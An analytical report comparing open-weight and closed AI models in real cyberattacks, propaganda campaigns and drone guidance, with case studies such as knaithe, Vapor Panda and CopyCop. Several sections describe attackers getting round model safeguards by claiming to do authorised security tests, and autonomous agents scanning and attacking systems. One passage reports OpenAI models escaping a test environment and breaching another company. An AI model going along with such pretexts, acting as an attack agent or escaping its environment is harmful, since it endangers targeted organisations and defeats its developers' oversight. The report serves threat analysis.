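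Running the model on the victim's machine would have been difficult, because even a quantised copy needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, and few office computers could spare that much without anyone noticing. Using a hosted copy avoided that problem but left the malware dependent on a company that could block its access. The security firm Cato Networks estimated, in an analysis included in AI Incident Database's *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (2025), that the attackers used about 270 Hugging Face access keys. The risk of being blocked may be why they used so many.

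The model probably added little to the attackers' abilities. They had written the task descriptions in advance, so a competent programmer could have put the resulting commands straight into the malware. Generating them during the attack might help the malware evade antivirus programs that look for familiar commands, but it also produces traffic to Hugging Face that a ministry's security staff could notice. It is unclear whether LAMEHUG stole anything of value. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments consider part of Russian military intelligence. MITRE also attributes it to APT28, but without that qualification.

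In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment). According to ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware*, PromptLock locally ran the smaller version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released that month.

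PromptLock turned out to be a university experiment that nobody had used against a real victim. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that the doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues had built it to see whether a model could carry out a complete ransomware attack. ESET learned this two days after its announcement, and The Hacker News (2025) added the correction to its story.

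The prototype shows that a small self-hosted model can write the scripts such an attack needs, at least in a laboratory. A complete run took about 23,000 tokens, which would cost roughly $0.70 through a commercial service, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. The article suggests that open models could help less skilled criminals by removing this cost. A criminal would gain more, however, from a model that no provider can switch off during a campaign.

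### The hacker known as knaithe

In the best-documented case involving an open-weight model, the model failed. In July 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai who used the names knaithe and KnYuan. The hacker had connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model use a command line and other tools, and sent it tasks over Telegram. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but the hacker used the model through DeepSeek's own hosted API.

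Unit 42 recovered the log of a session on 7 May. The agent apparently worked without further instructions after knaithe gave it an initial task. It downloaded public code for exploiting a recently disclosed flaw and found 84 systems running the affected program. It identified one vulnerable target, but that system's settings blocked the attack. The agent then compared ten families of software and chose one with about 25,000 installations in China. In a sample of roughly 100, it found three with vulnerable versions, but it could not break into them because the pages it needed required a login. A scan of more than 50 others found no way in.

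Accounts of the case disagree on whether the AI breached any systems. According to OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an incident summary marked as AI-generated, the agent did compromise systems. But Unit 42's researchers found, in their own report, that the autonomous attacks compromised none of their intended targets. The same hacker, working by hand with conventional tools, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The OECD summary seems to have merged the two campaigns.

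It is unclear how much AI was used in the manual attacks, if at all. Knaithe had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, access to the folders used for developing exploits, but no chat logs of its work there survived. The hacker had deleted a list of further targets, so Unit 42 could not tell how many other systems were attacked.

Unit 42 argues that the attack failed only narrowly, because ordinary settings on the targets stopped the agent and less careful organisations would have been exposed. This is true, but a hacker with the same public exploit code and a scanning program could have broken into those organisations too. The agent added the ability to drop an unpromising target and pick another unattended. Unit 42, whose parent company sells defences against such attacks, says this replaced hundreds of hours of manual work. That estimate seems high for checking about a hundred addresses,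 which ordinary scripts have long been able to do.

OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Knaithe sent traffic for Codex and for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through a third-party relay that made it harder to trace, but connected to DeepSeek directly, evidently not expecting DeepSeek to object. DeepSeek's appeal in this case was that it complied with the hacker's requests, not that it offered secrecy, so a closed model with equally weak safeguards might have served just as well.

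### TeamT5's claim that attacks doubled

In August 2026 the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 told Bloomberg that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and developing malware. Bloomberg's story, which NDTV carried as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, gives neither the number of attacks nor the periods TeamT5 compared.

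Without those figures, it is hard to know how much of the increase was real. A security firm counts only the attacks it notices. If the groups carried out 200 attacks in each of two years, and the firm noticed 20% of them in the first year and 45% in the second, its count would rise from 40 to 90 even though the number of attacks stayed the same. The use of AI could itself improve detection, because it leaves scripts and logs for investigators to find. TeamT5 had obtained some of these in recent months.

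Even if attacks doubled, AI may not have been the reason. The groups might have hired more people or received new orders from Beijing, and groups that were already expanding may have been the most eager to try new tools. A comparison with similar groups that had not adopted AI would help separate these explanations. TrendAI (2026), another security firm, found that states used AI in more stages of their intrusions in the first half of 2026 than in any earlier half-year it had tracked. This finding supports the claim that state hackers were adopting AI, but doesn't show that AI made them attack more often.

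The connection to open-weight models is looser still, because TeamT5 could not always identify the model. It said the hackers usually favoured DeepSeek. A group called Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploit code, and another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains, which takes little skill. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was "likely" DeepSeek. TeamT5 mentioned that DeepSeek can be customised, which would be an advantage of open weights, but a hosted version could have handled all of these tasks. It is unclear from the Bloomberg story whether the hackers hosted the model themselves.

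Chinese hackers also used American models. A group that TeamT5 calls Slime22 posed as an engineer doing a security test to get Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems. Another firm, CyCraft, found that a small company selling hacking software had used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. According to TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, hackers want Western models but find their safeguards much harder to get around. DeepSeek's ready availability therefore probably saves these groups some effort, though they could have used AI without it.

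TeamT5 had not recorded any attacks that used Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence about how dangerous K3 is, since the model had been available for only a few weeks. Cost is a plausible obstacle for some groups. The hacking-software company charged customers between $44,500 and $74,000 for its products, so hardware for K3 at $100,000 or more would have used up the income from two or three sales. The company could instead have paid a provider to run the model.

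### Larger campaigns in the second half of 2026

Several other investigations in 2026 found attackers using DeepSeek alongside closed models. Hunt.io, a firm that searches the internet for attackers' servers, published two of them. The July investigation, *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), began with a directory that the attackers had left open online. They used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro to rework exploits and write phishing pages. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers stole employee data from a government system in Thailand and breached a citizen complaints system in Afghanistan.

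In September Hunt.io described a separate campaign in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026). The operator built a program that divided the work among several agents and could switch them between Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek. Some requests went directly to DeepSeek and Alibaba, while others went through the operator's private relays. The operator took over systems belonging to Beijing's Fengtai district government and copied 822 account records and some patients' health information. Given that target, the operator was probably not working for the Chinese state.

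The agents organised much of this campaign, but the break-ins still depended on conventional scripts, leaked passwords and published exploit code. One agent wrongly recorded that an attack had succeeded, and others kept receiving tasks based on that record even after more than 27 follow-up tests had failed. A patient human might have noticed sooner, but an attacker who pays little for each attempt can tolerate a lot of wasted work.

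Four more groups became publicly known in October. Researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike examined the groups' servers and found that they had mostly used Claude, but also DeepSeek's open-weight models, in attacks between May and August. One group worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, reports that one group compromised at least 15 organisations in Argentine health care. All four got around the models' safeguards, often by claiming to be doing authorised security tests. The Russian- and Indonesian-speaking groups showed less technical skill but still broke into several targets. This is some evidence that AI helps less skilled hackers, although the main tool was Claude, a closed model.

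#### Vapor Panda

The largest reported campaign to use an open-weight model began on 17 October 2026. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to Vapor Panda, a group it links to China. The hackers used ARTEX, an open-source program in which several AI agents plan and run network security tests. They paired it with DeepSeek and a second, commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. In eleven days they targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms.

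Reports of how many organisations the group using ARTEX broke into range from nine to about 140. According to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026), CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders were active inside nine. The larger number comes from Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026), which reports CrowdStrike's assessment, made with moderate confidence, that about 70% of the targets were confirmed victims or showed signs of a successful intrusion. Nine is the safer minimum because the larger number includes organisations that only showed signs of intrusion. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that neither CrowdStrike nor the first news report cited confirmation from a government or a victim.

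In early December, news broke of an attack on Greece's foreign and justice ministries. Greek authorities suspect a known Chinese group but are still working out how far the intruders got, according to *Греческие министерства взломали. Власти подозревают известную китайскую группу* (Antipov, 2026). CrowdStrike had listed a Greek government body among Vapor Panda's targets (Cornelißen, *ARTEX*, 2026). *VAPOR PANDA και ARTEX* (iGuRu.gr, 2026) asked whether this was the same attack, but no public evidence yet proves a connection.

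Vapor Panda stands out for its volume of activity. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Kapko that a human intruder typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands may have been useless, as in the Fengtai campaign. A human operator still steered the agents, and Meyers said that only the speed and scale of the attacks were new. According to CrowdStrike, the agents let a small team pursue more targets than it could have handled manually.

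Low prices could matter a great deal to a campaign this broad. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone took in about 1.4 billion tokens. CrowdStrike has not identified the version of DeepSeek, but if it was V4-Pro, those tokens would cost about $17 at the rate in AISI's tests ($1.19 per 100 million tokens). At the rate for Claude Opus 4.5, they would cost about $1,190. Two hundred such intrusions would cost roughly $3,300 with DeepSeek and $238,000 with Opus. The estimate is crude, because most targets probably needed far fewer tokens, but it suggests that DeepSeek would let an ordinary criminal gang afford a campaign that only a state or a rich gang could afford to run with Opus.

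Kapko reports that Microsoft linked separate attacks that used ARTEX to another Chinese group, Storm-0940. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by hackers using AI agents in September and 126 in October, with one day of the month left. Those totals are not limited to open-weight models, and like TeamT5's count, they depend on what one company can see.

### What a closed developer can detect

State-linked hackers have also used closed models in large campaigns. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude Code in September against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* quotes Anthropic's estimate that AI performed 80% to 90% of the campaign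 and that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

Claude's refusals did not prevent the attacks, but Anthropic could watch the accounts, detect the campaign and shut it down. TheBlaze reports that the company was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Anthropic could also estimate how much of the work the model had done, because it had the conversations. With a self-hosted model, the victims would have had to discover the intrusions themselves and might never have learned that a model was involved.

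A developer's records can help trace a breach even when no hacker is responsible. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed a security breach, and OpenAI then announced that its own models had escaped from a test environment and caused it (Palmer, 2026, *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*). A person who lost control of a self-hosted agent would have less reason to report it, and nobody else would have the agent's records.

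Hosting a model produces this kind of evidence only if the company looks for misuse and publishes what it finds. DeepSeek's servers handled knaithe's requests, but the case became public because the agent had accidentally put the hacker's files online. DeepSeek did not respond when Bloomberg asked about TeamT5's findings. Companies that do publish also choose which cases to include. Anthropic (2026) describes the cases in its September threat report as the most notable it had found, not as typical misuse.

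### Why self-hosted attacks rarely appear

Public incident reports can't show what share of attacks uses open-weight models. Suppose 100 attacks used a monitored closed model and 100 used a self-hosted open-weight model. If 30 of the first group and three of the second became public, open-weight models would appear to account for about 9% of attacks, when the true share is half. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the published counts can't be corrected for this bias.

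Investigators who don't rely on company records have mostly relied on the hackers' mistakes:

| Case | Open-weight model | Where the model ran | How investigators learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Hugging Face's service | Malware in phishing emails |
| PromptLock (prototype) | gpt-oss | Locally | ESET found the program |
| Hunt.io's July case | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Unclear | Open directory |
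| knaithe | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's service | Agent exposed the hacker's files |
| Groups tracked by TeamT5 | DeepSeek and others | Unclear | Scripts and logs |
| Fengtai campaign | DeepSeek and Qwen | Developers' services; unclear behind the relays | Open directories |
| CrowdStrike's four groups | DeepSeek | Unclear | Open servers |
| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek | Unclear | Victim monitoring and an exposed control server |

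Servers that attackers leave open by mistake give a less biased picture than a closed developer's reports, because they can expose an attacker's files whichever model the attacker uses. IT Brew quotes Unit 42's Andy Piazza on reading knaithe's configuration files and chat logs, which showed where each request went. If knaithe had been running DeepSeek privately, the same files would probably have shown it. The lack of confirmed self-hosting on such servers is therefore some evidence that self-hosting was uncommon among the hackers who left them open. It is much weaker evidence about careful hackers, who are more likely to self-host and less likely to leave a server open.

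Closed models still appear more often in some collections of logs. Cisco's security research team, Talos, studied AI records that hackers had accidentally exposed. *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026) reports that most involved closed models. But the records included prompt histories from Claude Code, Codex and similar products, and Talos notes that using cloud-based models leaves such histories on the user's machine. The study found that hackers of all skill levels use closed models, but it can't establish how many prefer private ones.

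Download figures suggest that many people want models that don't refuse requests. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 22 million downloads in 30 days of models with labels such as "uncensored". Most of those users may have wanted fiction, sexual content or fewer refusals, and one person can download many models. ThreatDown also traced criminal chatbots such as WormGPT and Xanthorox and found that their operators rented AI from other companies instead of building their own. SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act* lists Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba among the companies whose services these chatbots used. Renting is evidently easier for the sellers than maintaining servers, even though they risk losing their accounts.

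Hackers may also be able to avoid hardware costs and a provider's scrutiny by stealing access to someone else's model. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes attackers who built an agent to take over AI models left exposed online and used the models to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency. If the owners were hosting the models themselves, any records would be on their own machines, and an owner who left a model exposed might not check them.

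Investigators who find an attack may still not be able to identify the model used. The model's name appeared in LAMEHUG's code because the malware had to send the model requests during the attack. A hacker who uses a model beforehand to write malware doesn't have to leave that reference. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, discusses a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its collection of malware, and expects this to make it harder to recognise a group by its tools. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, also argues that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish. Both concerns also apply to closed models, but the developer of a closed model may still have a record of the conversation in which the malware was written.

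## Disinformation in experiments and exposed operations

Propagandists have to publish what their models write, so researchers can study the output even when no company has a record of the requests. Some careless operators have also published parts of their instructions to the model.

An influence campaign needs content, such as articles and posts, that persuades people and reaches enough of them. Open-weight models save little money on producing content, because closed models already write it very cheaply, but they let an operator avoid refusals and account bans. They could make persuasion cheaper, since an operator can adapt a small downloaded model to persuade. They help least with reaching an audience, which depends on social media companies, influencers and readers.

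### What AI added to one propaganda site

Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people during the 2016 US election and published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025). In 2023 a single fake American news site, DC Weekly, which belonged to a Russian influence operation, averaged about 650 articles a week. At first it copied stories from outlets such as the Russian state broadcaster RT.

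On 20 September 2023 the site's operators began rewriting stories with GPT-3, a closed OpenAI model whose name appeared by mistake in one of the articles. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site before and after the switch and found that its daily output rose to 2.4 times the earlier level. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline. They had no similar site without AI for comparison, and the operators may have made other changes at the same time.

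AI also gave the operators more choice of material. They could translate Russian state media and slant mainstream American stories, whereas before they had relied on outlets that already had the slant they wanted. Leaked notes show that they asked the model for a cynical tone about the US government and had it score possible source articles, presumably to help decide which to use.

Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine to test how persuasive they were. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. GPT-3 roughly matched the partisan writers whose work the site used to steal. But the participants were paid to read the articles, so the survey doesn't show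 how many people would have chosen to read them.

### Which models will write propaganda

DC Weekly got these benefits from a closed model, so open weights add to the risk mainly where closed models refuse. In July 2026 Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked media and accounts. The requests didn't mention where the claims came from or whether they were true. A selection of the results shows how widely models differ:

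| Model | Weights | Promoted the claim | Made the claim more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 9% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 25% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 45% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 62% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Closed | 64% | 2% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 76% | 6% |
| Ministral 14B | Open | 91% | 62% |

The share of answers that promoted the claim includes those that made it more harmful. Mistral's small Ministral models often invented details that made a claim worse. These details could help a propagandist or make the claim too absurd to believe.

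The nine open-weight models promoted the claims 71% of the time on average, and the eight closed models 39%. Much of this difference comes from Anthropic's three models. Without them, the average for closed models is 55%. Kimi K3's low figure partly reflects political censorship, some of which comes from a filter on Moonshot's own service that would not affect people who run the model themselves.

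A propagandist whom Claude turns away can therefore get much of the same text from another closed model without an elaborate jailbreak. The company may still notice and close the account, a risk the benchmark doesn't measure. The benchmark also tests only requests in English.

### CopyCop's own models

At least one Russian operation appears to have moved from a closed model to its own copies of open-weight ones. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2024) named John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, as the reported owner of DC Weekly. The company thinks he very likely also runs CopyCop, a network of fake news sites that other researchers call Storm-1516, with support from Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. Dougan has denied that an earlier group of such sites was part of a Russian influence operation.

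Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) lists several signs that the CopyCop network hosts its own models. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were poor at amplifying Russian news. Dougan also mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama and described asking the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on. In an interview with French television, Dougan showed a script that restarts Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. A web domain linked to Dougan had a login page for software often used to chat with self-hosted models. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have reported that the GRU helped pay for the servers.

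This is stronger evidence of self-hosting than investigators have for any of the reported cyberattacks, but the evidence for the exact model is weaker. Recorded Future named two modified versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, partly because they were the most popular uncensored versions available. It also relied on an article containing a note from the model about its knowledge cutoff, a date that models often get wrong.

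Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) tested the claim in *Propaganda Forensics* on 2,646 French articles from 84 CopyCop sites. They had seven models rewrite each article, on the theory that a model changes AI-written text less than human writing. Llama and its two uncensored versions changed CopyCop's articles less than articles from the mainstream French press. But so did a Mistral model and another derived from Mistral, and the Mistral model showed the largest difference. The result is compatible with CopyCop using Llama, but it doesn't distinguish Llama from the Mistral models. It also can't rule out a closed model, because all seven models were open-weight.

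The articles are better evidence of the instructions than of the model itself. One still contained a checklist, written by the model, marking as done the instructions to remove references to other media, condemn President Macron and Ukraine's leaders, and write positively about Putin. An automated check found leaked comments, invented expert credentials or stray English in 238 articles, about 9% of the total. That count is approximate because nobody compared it with human judgements.

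Recorded Future suggests that uncensored models cause such mistakes because removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. That may be part of the explanation, but DC Weekly also leaked its instructions when it used GPT-3, and operators who publish thousands of articles without reading them will make mistakes with any model.

#### Many sites, few readers

CopyCop set up more than 300 websites in 2025 up to September, including its first in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Most seem to have had little purpose beyond looking like news sites. Of 35 aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own false stories or received any mention on social media. The other 29 recycled ordinary news.

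The false stories themselves spread further because pro-Russian influencers share them. Recorded Future says the stories routinely reach the third and fourth of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far their stories spread. Stories in the third category circulate on several social media platforms, and those in the fourth get into mainstream media. The network has also reached the fifth, which requires celebrities or other prominent people to amplify the stories. Wide spread doesn't show that a story changed minds, because it may have spread among people who already believed it or were mocking it.

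In 2023, before Llama 3 existed, the operation had one of its best-known successes with a false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. The operators had crafted the story carefully, and the rewritten news around it made the site look real. Open-weight models may have made the later network harder for a company to shut off, but there is no sign that they gave it a bigger audience.

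### Training a small model to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiment on persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models. The researchers, some of them from AISI, chose 707 political positions, such as support for a particular policy. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the model argued for it. The measured effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

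Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than the researchers had reason to fear. Using ten times as much computing in a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial training.

The researchers then tried two ways of making open-weight models more persuasive. Fine-tuning them on about 9,000 successful conversations added a statistically insignificant 0.26 points. The second method used a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the open-weight model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the best predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to an average of 7.3.

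With the reward model, the effect of Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6 points to about 9. This was level with or slightly above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (8.6), but below GPT-4.5 (10.5) and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o (11.8).

This comparison matters because an activist could run Llama 3.1 8B on a laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could potentially build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on closed models. If persuasion depended mainly on model size, the advantage would instead go to the companies that own the largest models and the customers they accept.

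The experiment supports that conclusion less directly than it seems to, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. The small open-weight model matched a large closed one with another closed model choosing its replies, a method that doesn't require access to a model's weights. Fine-tuning the open-weight models had no clear effect, although Kobi Hackenburg says in Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* that very small models can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

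An operator who wanted to avoid OpenAI would need an open-weight reward model, which seems feasible, though the experiment didn't test one. The operator would also need thousands of conversations with people whose opinions had been measured. Paying participants £12 an hour for 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000. A state or a well-funded campaign could easily afford this, and could then share the result with groups that couldn't.

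#### The cost in accuracy

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims in a conversation, but more claims usually came with more errors. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to focus on facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Using the reward model with the open-weight models reduced their share of accurate claims by only 2.2 percentage points. Combining the most persuasive options raised the estimated effect to 15.9 points, but about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

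When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that false claims were not what changed people's minds. Unlike a health agency, a propagandist could ignore such errors until somebody checked the claims.

#### Conversations and articles

These results don't apply directly to CopyCop, which publishes articles. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later. But the participants had signed up for a paid study, and few people would otherwise spend nine minutes arguing about policy with a stranger's chatbot.

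Much of AI's persuasive advantage over humans may also disappear in short exchanges. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading closed models with elite debaters, including four world champions, and the models won by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and messages of about 50 words, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Replies on social media are often that short or shorter. Even so, an operator who gets a champion debater's results for the price of a few tokens gains a great deal, provided people read the messages.

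### Whether text or distribution limits influence

Sceptics argue that propagandists find it harder to get attention than to produce text. They had plenty of text before AI, as DC Weekly's copied articles show, and producing more doesn't give people more time to read it. The results of several Russian operations support this view. Meta called one of them, Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian covert operation it had seen since 2017, but CyberScoop reports that Meta's analysts had not seen real users do much to spread the operation's fake news sites.

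Another pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, seeks readers by emailing its own fakes to hundreds of media and fact-checking organisations and asking them to investigate, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. A debunking by a real news outlet may reach more people than the campaign can reach alone.

Even a large audience doesn't prove influence. The Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, but researchers still disagree about what difference it made. Josh Goldstein, who has studied how persuasive AI propaganda is, warns in an article by Hanks against assuming that a campaign is effective just because it uses AI. During the conflict of 2025 and 2026 with the United States and Israel, Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated images and videos that exaggerated Iran's military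 strength. Quelle and colleagues cite this as an example of how quickly states can put AI to use, but that speed doesn't show whether the campaign persuaded anyone.

Volume could matter more if the text is meant for chatbots rather than people. The Moscow-based Pravda network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, and some researchers suspect that it wanted chatbots to absorb them. Dougan has openly described a similar aim. A chatbot that finds the same claim on fifty sites might treat them as fifty separate sources. This would let an operator gain influence without first attracting human readers, but only if search engines and AI companies fail to filter out the sites.

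#### Groups of AI-run accounts

The main reply to the sceptics is that AI can also help distribute disinformation. A person can maintain only a limited number of convincing fake identities. AI agents could run thousands, each with its own history and opinions, and have them answer real users and one another. They could also repeat one message in different words, which would make copies harder to spot. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* connects this tactic with people's tendency to believe claims they have heard before.

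GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, claims in internal documents to have a "Smart Propaganda System" that aims messages at individual social media users. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages of these documents, which became public in August 2025. DiMolfetta reports in *Researchers detail new ‘gray zone conflict’ in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* that the company had built profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans. The researchers say it has also run campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, although nobody has publicly confirmed direct control by the Chinese government, according to Defense One (2025).

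The profiles show whom GoLaxy was watching but don't establish whom it reached. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) places the company among for-profit firms that help the Chinese Communist Party influence opinion abroad. Such firms have customers to impress, so their product descriptions are weak evidence of how many real people the accounts reach, let alone persuade.

Open weights may not have mattered much to GoLaxy either. Brett Goldstein, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Thomson that some documents mention DeepSeek. As a Beijing company, GoLaxy could use DeepSeek's hosted service with little fear that an American developer would close its account.

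Tokens are a small part of the cost of such a network. If 1,000 accounts each wrote 50 replies a day, and the model read 2,000 tokens and wrote 200 for each reply, the tokens would cost $300 a day, or 0.6 cents a reply, at Moonshot's October price for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The saving from self-hosting would matter to a lone activist but hardly to a government.

The accounts themselves are harder to replace. Bluesky suspended 65% of Operation Overload's fake accounts. At that rate, an operator would have to create about 2,900 accounts to keep 1,000, and new accounts start without followers. X took little action against the same campaign, so the effort required depends heavily on the platform.

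The reply is therefore partly right. AI can replace many of the people who used to run fake accounts, but it can't supply followers or stop a platform from deleting the accounts. A company that hosts a model might notice one customer writing as a thousand different people, and self-hosting prevents that. The social media platform can still look for accounts that share internet addresses, sign up together or post at the same time, whichever model writes their replies.

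## Drones and other semi-autonomous physical attacks

The software on an attack drone runs on a chip inside the aircraft, so nobody can watch for misuse the way a company that hosts a language model can look for propagandists and hackers among its customers. Most of this software is also much smaller and older than the models used to write propaganda or break into networks, so limits on publishing large language models would hardly affect it.

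In a semi-autonomous attack, a person chooses the target or launches the weapon, and software carries out part of the attack, such as navigation or the final approach. A fully autonomous weapon can choose its target without a person. *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes the US Defense Department's test that such a weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

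### The weak point of a piloted drone

Most attack drones in Ukraine are small "first-person-view" drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. A jammer drowns out the radio signal with a stronger one. Armies often place jammers beside the things they want to protect, so a pilot may lose control in the last few hundred metres, when steering matters most. Hills and buildings can also cut the link as the drone descends.

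Software can take over for the last stretch of a drone's flight to its target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, describes how this usually works. The pilot finds and confirms a target, then hands control to a program that keeps the target in view and flies the drone towards it. Jamming the radio link after the handover doesn't help the defender, because the program doesn't use the link.

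| Type of drone | What a person does | What software does | Effect of jamming near the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | Steers until impact | Little | Often defeats the attack |
| Preset route | Enters fixed coordinates before launch | Flies there, usually by satellite navigation | Can send the drone off course |
| Guided final approach | Finds and confirms the target | Flies the last stretch | Little, once the software is in control |
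| Fully autonomous | Launches the drone | Searches for a target, chooses it and attacks | Little |

Drones with a preset route or a guided final approach are semi-autonomous. A drone on a preset route needs no AI, but it cannot follow a moving target, and false satellite signals can divert it. Ukraine reported diverting 95 of 188 Russian drones this way on one night in November 2024.

Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. Both armies fly some that trail a fibre-optic cable, according to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's journal. The cable carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal, but its weight reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry and shortens its flight.

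### Small models and old code

Developers of these drones use two kinds of free software. The first is the autopilot, which keeps the aircraft steady and flies it between preset points. The best known, ArduPilot, is a hobbyist project almost twenty years old. It is ordinary code with no trained weights.

The other kind is the image-recognition model, which marks objects such as vehicles in camera images. YOLOv5, a popular family of these models from 2020, can count cars at a junction or find faults on a production line. Its largest version has about 140 million weights. Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on a laptop, has nearly 200 times as many, and Kimi K3 has 20,000 times as many.

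The models have to be small because a cheap chip must process each video frame before the next one arrives. Small models can also be more accurate. A team at Ukraine's defence ministry found that several models, each trained on one type of footage, analysed reconnaissance video better than a single comprehensive model.

Finished drone software is less open than the public models it is built on. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies build on public vision models and then encrypt their drone software, because an enemy can copy captured hardware within weeks. One widely used guidance system won't lock on to a target unless the pilot has entered a PIN before the mission. A group that downloads a public model therefore gets a general tool, without the battlefield footage and testing that turned similar tools into weapons.

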